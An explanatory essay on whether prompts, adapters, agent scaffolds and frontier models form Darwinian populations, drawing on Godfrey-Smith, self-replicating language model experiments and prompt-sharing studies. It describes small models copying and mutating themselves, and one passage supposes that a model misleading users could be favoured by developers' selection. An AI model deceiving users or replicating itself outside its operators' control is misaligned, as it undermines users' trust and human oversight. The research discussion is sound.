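# Do prompts, adapters, agent scaffolds and code evolve in a more Darwinian way than whole AI models?

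## What makes a population Darwinian, and which AI artifacts might qualify

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population whose members differ, pass their differences on and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Charles Darwin developed the idea for plants and animals. Biologists have since applied it to genes, cells and viruses, and other writers have tried applying it to ideas, business firms and technologies. Some researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where it is not obvious what the members of the population are.

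The members of an evolving population could be whole AI models, or the small files that people put around a model to steer or equip it, such as written instructions, add-on weights and helper programs. Only a few developers make frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, because training them costs so much. The small files cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a text editor can change most of them. They therefore look like better candidates for Darwinian evolution, but whether they are depends on what a Darwinian process requires.

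Suppose a programmer writes a prompt (instructions in ordinary language) that tells a model how to review code. She posts it, and a few hundred people paste it into their own projects. One adds a line telling the model to look for security holes first, and another cuts the prompt to half its length. Colleagues copy both edited versions, so the prompt now has a family tree. Within a week, the version with the security line has spread and the short one has died out.

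Developers train a frontier model over months, run many identical copies for the public, and later replace it with a successor. The successor usually draws a good deal from the model before it, so this is also descent of a kind. But with frontier models it is much harder to say what counts as an offspring, how many there are, and which traits came from the parent.

### Lewontin's three conditions

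The usual starting point is three conditions listed by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*. Members of the population must vary in their traits. The variation must be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members. Different variants must also leave different numbers of offspring. The list does not mention genes or require new variation to arise at random. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) applies the same test to genes, organisms, groups, species, artifacts and ideas, and treats which of them pass as an empirical question.

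The family of prompts passes. The simplest mathematical model of selection, the replicator dynamics, shows how quickly such a population can change. Let p be the share of the population that belongs to type A, let a be the average number of copies that each A leaves, and let b be the same number for every other type. After one round of copying the new share is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If the version with the security line starts as 1 prompt in 100, and people copy it three times as often as they copy a rival, it makes up about 71% of the population after five rounds.

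That model assumes exact copying. With looser copying, Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee change. Suppose people copy two 100-word prompts once each and two 200-word prompts twice each, then discard the originals. Exact copying would raise the average length from 150 words to about 167. But if everyone who copies a long prompt also trims 25 words from it, the average stays at 150, even though the prompts vary, long prompts have longer offspring than short ones, and long prompts leave more copies.

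The Price equation, a more general description of evolution, separates the two effects:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz).

Here z is the trait (length, in the example) and w is the number of copies a member leaves, divided by the average number. The covariance term measures selection and is +16.7 words in the example. The other term, transmission, is the average change between a parent and its copies, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves, and is −16.7 words. The split is useful for files because someone who improves a prompt while copying it contributes to transmission and not to selection, so a population of prompts could get steadily better with hardly any selection.

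### Degrees of being Darwinian

Lewontin's yes-or-no test is too coarse for comparing prompts with models, because nearly anything that people copy and modify passes it. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A Darwinian population is any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. Paradigm cases meet the conditions fully and can produce new and complex adaptations, while marginal cases meet them weakly or in part. Between these are clear but minimal cases. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives an example in a symposium on the book, also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011). The cells of a worker ant divide, resemble the cells they came from, and carry mutations that sometimes affect how they divide. These cells pass Lewontin's test, but they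 can evolve very little.

Godfrey-Smith places populations along several dimensions. O'Connor (2012), in a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five.

Fidelity of heredity, written H, is how closely a copy resembles its original. DNA is copied with high fidelity. By Godfrey-Smith's figures, a dividing human cell makes about three errors per ten billion nucleotides, or roughly two point mutations across its six billion or so nucleotides. H is as high as it can be when a computer copies a file, and it drops when a person retypes the text from memory or a model paraphrases it.

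Fidelity has to be high because adaptation builds up from small improvements, and each has to survive copying long enough for the next to be added to it. When copying is too inaccurate, improvements are lost faster than they accumulate, which biologists call error catastrophe. For example, a prompt that gains one good sentence in each round of copying and loses two will not improve. Perfect fidelity also stops adaptation, because it produces no new variants. Selection can still sort the existing ones, but once the best has taken over there is nothing left to select. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this in experiments where language models reproduce themselves. A model can set its own mutation rate to zero, and its lineage then copies itself perfectly and stops evolving. Exact copying of weight files therefore does little by itself to make models Darwinian. Adaptation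 works best when copying is faithful but occasionally introduces a change, which is then copied faithfully too.

Abundance of variation, V, is the supply of heritable differences. Godfrey-Smith gives an example of low V in an exchange with the biologist David Queller, who had proposed treating each site in the genome as a separate population. Such a population can contain only four kinds of member, one for each DNA letter, so no new trait can appear once all four are present. A settings file with one on/off switch is similarly limited, while a 300-word prompt can vary in more ways than anyone could list.

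The supply of new variants also depends on the number of copies, which gives small files an advantage because they are easy to copy. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith explains how selection helps to create new things even though it acts only on existing variants. Suppose an animal's genome needs one more mutation to complete an eye. If the almost-complete genome is rare, the right mutation will probably never occur in it. If selection has made that genome common, the mutation could occur in any of many copies. The effect depends on the absolute number of copies, not their share of the population. By the same reasoning, a useful prompt held by ten thousand people has ten thousand chances of receiving its next improvement, far more than a model that one company keeps on its own servers.

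Competitive interaction, α, is how much one member's success in reproducing reduces the others' chances. Sterelny's example is the possums on two hills in Canberra, which are separated by a stretch of city, so a possum's success on one hill barely affects the possums on the other. Two prompts for the same job compete if a user who takes up one drops the other, but storage is so cheap that people often keep both. Sterelny also doubts that one number can describe competition. A tree competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, but trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other. Competition is probably local in the same way among prompts that circulate inside separate companies.

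The other two dimensions are continuity of the fitness landscape, C, and dependence on intrinsic character, S. C is high when small changes in a trait make small differences to success, as when slightly sharper vision gives an animal a slight advantage. In a file, high C means that changing a few words usually changes the results only a little. This is often untrue of program code, where one missing bracket can stop the whole program from working. S is high when success depends on a thing's own traits rather than its circumstances. It is lower when an animal leaves no young because lightning struck it, or when a prompt spreads only because it came bundled with a popular product.

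The five dimensions don't give exact scores. Godfrey-Smith calls the list "obviously incomplete" and suggests that ratings of high, intermediate and low may be the best anyone can do. O'Connor thinks even that may be too much to expect. A population with a moderately smooth fitness landscape throughout could have the same average value of C as one whose landscape is half flat and half jagged, though the two would evolve quite differently. Prompts may well be of the second kind, with many rewordings that do nothing and a few that ruin the result. It seems safest to use the five dimensions as a checklist and to distrust any total score.

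The list doesn't include speed of reproduction. People can copy and revise a prompt many times in an afternoon, while a frontier model takes months to train, but faster turnover doesn't make a process more Darwinian. If every member of a population reproduced ten times as quickly, the same changes would follow in a tenth of the time. Differences in speed within a population, however, can drive natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, one faster than the other. If type A splits every day and type B every second day, after ten days a single A has 1,024 descendants and a single B has 32. Every individual has exactly two offspring, so Lewontin's wording doesn't cover this case, even though A is taking over by natural selection.

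### Copying with borrowed machinery

Many writers who apply Darwin's theory outside biology start from replicators instead of populations. The biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull developed this approach. A replicator is anything whose structure passes to its copies, and the standard example is a gene. The theory also includes vehicles, or interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with their environment affect which replicators spread.

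Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution can occur without replicators. Height can evolve in a population where no two individuals are ever the same height, as long as children are closer in height to their parents than to everyone else. Sexual organisms also evolve, though no child is a copy of either parent. Natural selection requires this comparative resemblance, and copying is only one way to produce it. Sterelny concedes the point but thinks it leaves out something important. The Williams-Dawkins conjecture, as Sterelny calls it, is that evolution that builds complex things depends on high-fidelity inheritance, and that every feasible kind of such inheritance depends, directly or indirectly, on replication.

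The disagreement matters little for files. A prompt that someone pastes word for word is a replicator by any standard. If someone reads a prompt, half remembers it and writes it out again, it is barely a replicator, if at all, but on Godfrey-Smith's account it can still belong to an evolving population with a lower H. If Sterelny is right, prompts that spread mainly by paraphrase should show less cumulative improvement than those that spread by copy and paste.

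A file does not copy itself, of course. A person pastes it, a code-sharing platform duplicates it, or a model writes it out again. Godfrey-Smith has a category for this. Cells are simple reproducers, because the machinery that reproduces them is inside them. Animals and ant colonies are collective reproducers, since their parts can reproduce as well. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers: machinery outside them does the copying, as a cell does for a virus. (The word has no connection with the agent scaffolds of AI engineering.)

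A scaffolded reproducer can be a paradigm case of evolution, as HIV is. Godfrey-Smith gave this example in reply to Queller, who took him to be saying that scaffolded reproducers are second-rate Darwinian individuals. Their dependence on outside machinery makes reproduction fragile, because it stops when the machinery is gone, but evolution can run at full strength while the machinery is there. Large models share this dependence with small files, so it doesn't distinguish them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* likens its own replicators to viruses, since their environment supplies the execution, training and sampling as a host cell supplies its machinery.

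The example of viruses also helps answer whether copying a file counts as reproduction, given that the original passes on only a pattern and no material. The philosopher Jim Griesemer has proposed that reproduction requires offspring made partly out of their parents. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement because of retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. An infected cell builds the new virus particles from its own materials, and the parent virus contributes only their form. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, a description that also fits file copying well.

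Changing a file does not always reproduce it, however. When someone rewrites a prompt and saves it over the old version, the prompt changes without multiplying, like a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. Selection has little to act on when each parent can have at most one successor. Lineages begin to compete only when the old version stays in use somewhere, or when several people each take a copy and change it.

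A working AI agent combines a model with instructions, tools and a controlling program. These parts usually come from separate lines of descent, so it makes sense to test each kind of part separately rather than treat the whole agent as the thing that evolves. Sterelny raises a parallel case, the acacia trees that house colonies of ants, which guard the tree in return. The trees and ants reproduce separately, so the pair has no offspring of its own, even though they fit together so well that they look like a single product of evolution. Godfrey-Smith concludes that they evolved as separate populations, each forming part of the other's environment.

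### The artifacts

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns its input into output. They are what a developer keeps when training ends, and in this sense they are the model. Everything else on the list needs a host model to run.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's words. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Unlike a prompt, an adapter can't usefully be edited by hand, so new variants come from further training or from merging existing adapters.

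An agent scaffold, which some engineers call a "harness", is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can carry out a long task. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the tool code an agent calls together with the system prompt it reads, so the boundary between a scaffold and a prompt is not always sharp. A skill file is a text file, often with a few scripts attached, that tells an agent how to do one kind of task. A tool configuration is a settings file that lists the outside programs and services an agent may use and how to reach them.

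Several recent works support parts of the case that small artifacts evolve in a more Darwinian way than whole models. *What Survives Self-Evolution* follows lineages of copied harnesses. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) released a set of evolved prompts with its code, so the prompt is what changes over generations there. *Self-Replicating Language Models* deals with whole models. It concludes that a language model can be a Darwinian replicator, but its tests used small models. The only real large language model it tested was about the smallest available and could not pass on its full competence within the computing budget. The paper adds that large, capable models are "not on this path". A model that copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy would be closer to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive what the parent acquired during its life. These findings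 apply to models that copy themselves under a tight computing budget, and developers who copy and retrain models on purpose face different limits.

Other authors draw these distinctions differently. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Darwinian" for selection among existing variants, whether of models or agents, and "Lamarckian" only for learned improvements that later models or agents inherit. The "Evolvable AI" paper warns of a new major transition in evolution, while the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that human direction makes AI development different from natural selection.

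The most direct opposition comes from *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which holds that the relevant evolutionary entities are whole trained models and their lineages. It treats training a single model as development, like the growth of one organism. Fine-tuning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and training a next generation count as reproduction, and benchmark performance counts as fitness. This is a workable description of the industry, but it does not show that models are the only Darwinian population. Someone can share a LoRA adapter by passing on a few extra weights without copying the host model, so the adapter can have its own line of descent.

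No work found so far argues the full comparison, with prompts, adapters, scaffolds and frontier models all set against the same Darwinian criteria.

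## Whole frontier models as the case for comparison

A frontier model can leave descendants in two very different ways. Its developer can copy the finished weight file onto more machines or train a successor.

Copying a weight file is easy and exact. When customers leave one model for another, the second model's share of all running copies goes up, which is selection by Lewontin's conditions. But this selection only changes the shares of models that already exist, and new variants have to come from training. Running ten thousand copies of a model doesn't give a company ten thousand chances of an improvement, because nobody edits the copies one by one and computers hardly ever miscopy a file.

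Training a successor is expensive, rare and planned. Developers seldom publish what a model cost, so most figures are estimates. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses a database from the research group Epoch AI to track the record cost of a training run over time. The record rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

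Those sums cover only the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research computing at $4.1 billion in 2025. Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though part of that paid for running models for customers.

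### Models that reproduce themselves

A model that could copy and train itself might evolve without a developer. Arend Hintze, an artificial-life researcher at Dalarna University in Sweden, tests this in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, which compares five ways a language model could reproduce.

| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of one copy | Result |
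|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weight file | The exact weights | None | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Writes out a "genome" that trains a new model | The text of the genome | Errors in writing it out | Training a small model | Improves under selection |
| Copies its weights and mutates them | The weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves slightly and stalls |
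| Teaches a new model from its own output | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the genome | Billions of tokens and days of computing | Copies the genome almost exactly, but not the knowledge |
| Copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | The weights and a training text | Changes to the training text | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

In the second method, a small model receives a fixed phrase and writes out its genome, a short computer program. A sandbox that Hintze calls "the box" runs the program, which builds a new network and trains it on the program's own text. The new model can then write out the genome too. A language model picks each character by probability, so it sometimes picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

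The first genome was 1,791 bytes long, about a page of code. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 contained wrong characters, and none could reproduce. One saved its trained model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box could not find it. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the fitness landscape had almost no continuity, because nearly any change to the code prevented reproduction.

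Offspring did inherit harmless mutations. Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores, and in one offspring the word "ever" in a comment became "evs." All 20 of its offspring carried the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

To see whether selection could improve such a replicator, Hintze built a poor one on purpose. Its training settings depended on 48 comment lines, each of which pushed a setting slightly up or down, so a damaged line changed the result a little without breaking the program. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Hintze then ran populations of 100 in which every model had the same computing budget. A model that spent C units on its own training left

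k = (40 − C) / 1

offspring, rounded down, which gave the ancestor 24. After 16 generations the share of exact copies had risen to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the rise. Each had deleted a line break and so knocked out two of the 48 lines at once. The first made the network wider and the second raised its learning rate, and all 88 working models in the last generation carried both. This is natural selection in the full sense, with no one choosing the winners.

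The result depended on what counted as success. In an earlier trial, Hintze chose parents only by how fast they reproduced. A mutant that had almost stopped training filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

Another lineage carried instructions for a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and reached a perfect score after 107 steps. Its genome included code that varied the 64 letters of the game instructions and left the copying machinery mostly unchanged. Traits decayed when they were not under selection. A third lineage could at first answer questions about 100 facts, but after 300 steps of selection for copying alone, it could answer questions about 84 of them.

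The third method in the table matters more for frontier models because it uses the weights as the genome. The model writes a program that copies its weights and randomly changes a few. Hintze ran 100 populations of networks with 10,761 weights at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The ancestor got half of the block game's test cases right, and its working descendants averaged only 57% to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because broken models accumulated faster than selection removed them.

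Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a change in the weights had put a # into the line of code that makes the mutations, and Python ignores the rest of a line after a #. The program then copied the weights exactly, so none of the offspring had a fatal mutation, and these models took over the population. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

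These are tiny networks, and random changes to their weights mostly damage the program that does the copying. People successfully change the weights of large models by fine-tuning and merging them, but those changes are far from random. So the experiment provides little evidence about whether large models can vary usefully, but it shows how selection for reliable copying can remove the variation that further evolution needs.

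Hintze ran a test on a real model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is one of the smallest pretrained language models. The model's original training used about 36 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and on the order of 10²³ arithmetic operations, too many for Hintze to repeat. An Epoch AI overview lists Grok 4 as the largest training run then known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, thousands of times as many.

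Instead the parent taught its offspring, which started from random weights and learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token in text the parent had generated. The offspring soon copied the genome well, and from about 1 billion tokens onwards most of the genomes it wrote out worked. Knowledge was harder to pass on. After 2 billion tokens the offspring had recovered only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on seven benchmarks. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41%, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so it isn't clear how much further training would help.

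One child of this quality takes about two days on a data-centre chip, at a rental cost of $100 to $200. A child trained on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write a replicator itself, so Hintze had to train it to produce one. The smallest model that wrote one itself had 27 billion parameters.

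Commercial developers avoid the worst of these losses by keeping the original training data and adding to it. They still have to pay for more training to get a new variant, because copying a model costs almost nothing but doesn't change it.

### The model as the unit of selection

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, by Giulio Valentino Dalla Riva, makes the best case for putting whole models at the centre. Dalla Riva treats training as the growth of a single organism, so in this account selection happens only between finished models and their lineages.

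The trait they inherit is an encoding, the set of differences in the world that show up in a model's predictions. Suppose one text contains a valid proof and another a subtly invalid one. If a model predicts the same next words after both, whatever else the prompt contains, its encoding merges the two cases. A better encoding merges fewer cases that matter for the model's tasks.

Dalla Riva then states what would make such lineages a Darwinian population. There is heredity if new models inherit substantial structure from their parents, which may be weights, architecture, training recipe, dataset or tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). There is variation if changes to that structure give the lineages different encodings. There is differential reproduction if success in use makes developers more likely to copy, keep, fine-tune, distil or build on a lineage, and if that success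 depends on how the whole model performs across its tasks.

The simplest version of the population model gives lineage i a fitness of

F_i = C − Δ_i,

where C is a constant and Δ_i is the extra prediction error that comes from merging cases that the tasks distinguish. A lineage's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to its fitness. If C is 1 and three lineages have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, their chances are 41%, 36% and 23%, so the average error tends to fall over the generations. With so few models, however, luck matters a great deal. If the next generation also has three members, the best lineage leaves no descendant about one time in five. Developers don't draw lots, of course, but a good model can still end without a successor because its company runs out of money or changes its plans.

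Two of Dalla Riva's results support the focus on models. One is that, while the weights stay fixed, a prompt can only bring out distinctions that the model can already make. Asking the model to reason step by step can help it use a distinction it has, but only a change to the weights can add one it lacks. An explanation of an AI system's abilities therefore has to start with its model.

But that does not make models the better Darwinian population. A cell also limits what a virus inside it can do, and viruses still evolve well within those limits.

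Competition between whole models also has a role that training alone could not fill, because it can favour abilities that training on text hardly rewards. Such training rewards a model for predicting the next token, but developers use benchmarks and users' preferences to decide which models to keep and build on. Whether a proof is valid or a program correct may barely affect the next token but greatly affect a benchmark score.

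Dalla Riva tested the population model on small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. The average error fell weakly but steadily, and the results varied about as much as the theory predicts. Dalla Riva drew the parents by the rule that the theory assumes, so the experiment checks the mathematics but doesn't test how companies behave. Dalla Riva thinks the assumptions are more plausible in laboratory populations than in commercial markets.

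Some departures from the assumptions do little harm. For instance, deliberate engineering can speed up the search for better encodings without changing which encodings are better. Commercial models probably also depart from the assumptions in more serious ways. The theory assumes that tasks stay roughly the same for a while, but developers and customers keep moving to harder ones. It also assumes that a lineage's fitness doesn't depend on its rivals, but a model that is good at programming is worth more when no competitor is good at it. The theorems don't cover a model that loads a different LoRA adapter for each task, because its weights don't stay fixed.

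### The parts that pass between models

Eric Drexler takes a different view in *The Resource Frame*, a January 2026 revision of an essay first published as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). Drexler writes that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive, so it doesn't reward a system for keeping itself in existence. Training keeps parameter settings that reduce error. Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently, procedures that reliably produce useful models, and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want.

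Parameters fit the Darwinian criteria badly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters. Even a useless intermediate state contributes to the next one, whereas, as Drexler points out, an organism that fails to reproduce contributes nothing. There is no population of parameter settings, so no setting can leave more copies than another. In terms of the Price equation, all the improvement comes from the transmission term rather than the selection term.

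Architectures, procedures and datasets fit a Darwinian account much better than whole models do. Research teams copy them from papers and shared code, change them, and drop the versions that work less well. A team can adopt another team's design straight away, whereas bats, in Drexler's example, will never acquire the wings of birds. OpenAI's spending in 2024 is also consistent with this account. If about nine-tenths of research computing goes on work other than the final runs, most of the variants a developer tries are probably trial models, which it discards once it has learned something about the method.

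*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the human genome to the code that trains a model, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. Like Dalla Riva, it treats training as development, but it treats the code as what is inherited and the engineers' work as evolution. Hintze's first replicators inherit in this way, since their genome is a training program and each generation learns its weights from scratch. If the comparison is right, a frontier model descends from its predecessor largely through files that are easy to copy, although developers keep many of them private.

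Dalla Riva and Drexler disagree more about which things to count than about the facts. Dalla Riva accepts that techniques spread between companies and lists this as horizontal transfer. Biologists can likewise say that selection acts on whole animals and also changes how common their genes are.

The choice between the two views depends on how far a model's parts are inherited together. An animal gets its genes together from its parents. A new model may take its data and weights from its predecessor, in which case it makes sense to follow the lineage of models. But it may also take its architecture from one competitor and its training method from another. It could then resemble other new models more than it resembles its predecessor, and the lineage would fail the test of heredity. Neither author measures this resemblance.

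In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry uses Drexler's argument to support a stronger claim, that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving people because its propagation does not depend on whether the deception works. This is more convincing for a single running copy than for a lineage. If users prefer a model that misleads them, and its developer bases the next model on it because it is popular, the deception has helped the lineage to continue. This is consistent with Drexler's essay, in which he expects selection to favour systems that please people.

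### Fidelity, variation and turnover

Frontier models are a marginal case of a Darwinian population, and the reason is mostly that there are so few of them.

The fidelity of whole frontier models depends on which event counts as reproduction. Copying a weight file reproduces the model perfectly. Fidelity is harder to rate in a successor, because its developer may continue training the old weights, which should preserve a good deal, or start again with a new architecture and new data. Hintze's child model kept only a third of its parent's lead over guessing, which shows how much performance can be lost when only the parent's output is available. Commercial successors usually do better than their predecessors, but that doesn't show how much they inherited. The fidelity of successors is probably intermediate, and it must vary from one release to the next.

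Variation among frontier models is limited because only a few of the enormous number of possible models are built. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, the first being Grok-3 in February 2025. Cost keeps the number down. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

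Each new model also combines many changes. If it does well, its developer may not know which change was responsible, and a harmful change can survive because it came with a useful one. Trial runs help to separate the effects, but then much of the sorting again happens before the finished model exists.

Frontier models are replaced faster than the cost of training might suggest. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counts a new flagship model from the major developers every 38 days in 2023 and every 8 days in 2026. With seven developers, the 2026 rate is on average one release per developer about every eight weeks. *Plotting AI model release cadence* uses a stricter definition of a major release. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026, it finds 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek, or one every three to eight months for each company. A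 release may be an existing model trained further and given a new number, rather than a full new generation.

The leading model also changes quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Epoch AI's data that GPT-4 led for about a year, after which the lead changed hands 17 times and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks. A model that loses the lead doesn't necessarily die out, since older models often stay in use and can still serve as parents.

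Even if every major release counts as a generation, Anthropic's models went through only 13 in three and a half years. Hintze's replicators took 16 generations to become reliable copiers, and selection acted on a population of 100.

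## Prompts that people copy and edit

Prompts are far more numerous than frontier models. For *DiffusionDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 14 million images from the public chat server of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Users of that one server had written 1.8 million different prompts to make them.

Many of these prompts include stock phrases. Someone who wants a picture of a lighthouse describes the lighthouse and then adds "highly detailed", "8k" or "trending on artstation". (ArtStation is a website where illustrators show their work.) *Prompting AI Art* (2023) calls such phrases quality boosters, because people add them to improve the picture whatever its subject. Users often didn't know why a phrase worked. Wang and colleagues repeat a comparison of these users to wizards, who add a spell to their book once they have seen it work.

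### Phrases spread more than whole prompts

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, found the word "artstation" in 484,898 of about 2.2 million prompts from DiffusionDB, or 22%. Whole prompts passed between people much less often, as only 0.94% of distinct prompts had more than one user. The most widely shared prompt was "dream", with 133 users. "Test" and "cat" were also near the top, and people probably typed all three independently. The phrase is therefore a better candidate for a replicator than the prompt. Each prompt is a new combination of phrases from several sources, much as an animal is a new combination of genes.

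*A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) points out that nobody can read the prompt off the finished picture, so people have to see the text to copy a phrase from it. On the Stable Diffusion server, users typed their prompts in shared channels, where everyone could see which prompt had produced an image they liked. Some people also write prompts for others to vary. *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) describes templates that keep a visual style and leave blanks where each new user supplies the subject.

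New variants appear within minutes. Xie and colleagues divided the log into sessions, ending a session whenever a user paused for half an hour. The median session contained five prompts, and the median change from one prompt to the next was five words.

People often reuse their own prompts, so repetition alone doesn't show that a prompt has spread. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied seven months of prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share images and modified versions of Stable Diffusion. After removing exact duplicates, they compared prompts by their first 20 words and found that 67% had a near-duplicate, with at least 16 words in common. But one family of 34,786 near-identical prompts came from only 928 users, an average of about 37 each.

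### Whether phrases spread because they work

Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022), in *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, tested whether popular phrases produce more attractive pictures. They took the 100 most popular phrases from the Stable Diffusion server and used an automated search to try combinations of them. Paid raters saw two groups of pictures, made from the same description with different added phrases, and chose the more attractive group. These comparisons gave each of 56 combinations an average rank, with 56 the best possible. On 12 descriptions that the search had not used, the average rank was 5.4 with no added phrases, 12.5 with the 15 most popular phrases, and 38 with the search's best combination.

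Popular phrases improved the pictures, but much better combinations were available. Adding words may have helped in itself. In a separate set of rated pictures, Xie and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.197) between prompt length and rating.

Phrases can also spread for reasons that have little to do with their effect. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) notes that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended "trending on artstation" and several other common phrases. The guides' writers may have chosen phrases that worked, but in that case a few people did the selecting and thousands copied the result. Some phrases will also become common by chance when people copy whatever they see.

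To show that a phrase spread because of its own traits, a researcher would have to measure how much it improves pictures and compare its later spread with that of rival phrases that users had seen equally often. Among the image studies, Pavlichenko and Ustalov's test comes closest, but it measures only the phrases' effect on pictures, not their later spread.

### Prompts in products and software projects

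Companies and programmers also write prompts once and run them many times. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Most were leaked, so some may be incomplete or altered. To detect copying, they looked for shared five-word sequences. Of the sequences in the prompt of the coding agent RooCode, 54% also occur in the prompt of another agent, Cline. This is a clear case of descent, because RooCode's developers started from Cline's public code. The prompt of Tencent's CodeBuddy shares 50% of its sequences with Cline's, and the sentence stating the model's identity differs only in the name.

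Other prompts are similar but show no sign of copying. The prompts of the coding agents Devin and Amp score 0.915 for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical, but share almost no five-word sequences. Their developers probably faced the same problems and found similar answers, just as sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes. Similarity of meaning is therefore poor evidence that one prompt descends from another.

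RooCode's prompt is an offspring in the full sense because Cline's prompt stayed in use alongside it. Programmers more often save a new version of a prompt over the old one. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) looked for changes of this kind in 1,568 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They ended up with 1,262 distinct changes in 243 projects, about five per project, and divided them into 1,463 separate edits.

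| Kind of edit | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding new content | 440 | 30.1% |
| Changing the meaning of existing content | 373 | 25.5% |
| Rewording without changing the meaning | 254 | 17.4% |
| Removing content | 129 | 8.8% |
| Changing the layout | 116 | 7.9% |
| Correcting spelling or grammar | 71 | 4.9% |
| Replacing fixed text with a variable | 34 | 2.3% |
| Reordering | 29 | 2.0% |
| Unclear | 17 | 1.1% |

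Additions outnumbered removals by more than three to one, so these prompts tended to grow. Programmers hardly ever changed the basic task. Most edits that targeted a particular part of a prompt changed detailed instructions or limits on what the model should do.

Some edits made a prompt contradict itself. One programmer told a model to write code in chunks of 150 lines instead of 400, but left a request for "the next 400 lines" at the end. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed only 15 such cases, which suggests that most edits leave a prompt coherent. They could seldom check whether an edit improved the results. Only 21.9% of programmers' notes on their changes mentioned the prompt. Of 101 projects with such notes, just seven had tests or sample inputs that could be used to compare the model's answers before and after an edit.

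Prompts do pass between projects, but their descent is hard to trace. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,800 prompts in 92 repositories and found that 10.1% were exact duplicates. Most of the duplicates were within a single repository, and only 260 different prompts appeared in more than one. Of the 67 repositories that existed to collect prompts, only five named any authors. More than half of the prompts contained spelling mistakes, which could help to trace descent, as the copied "evs." did in Hintze's experiment. Li and colleagues counted the mistakes only as a sign of poor quality.

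*Prompts in the Wild* (2026) provides plenty of material for such tracing, with 57,500 different prompts from public code on GitHub. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025), a research agenda, lists two open questions: how prompts change over a project's life and how they pass between projects.

### Jailbreak prompts

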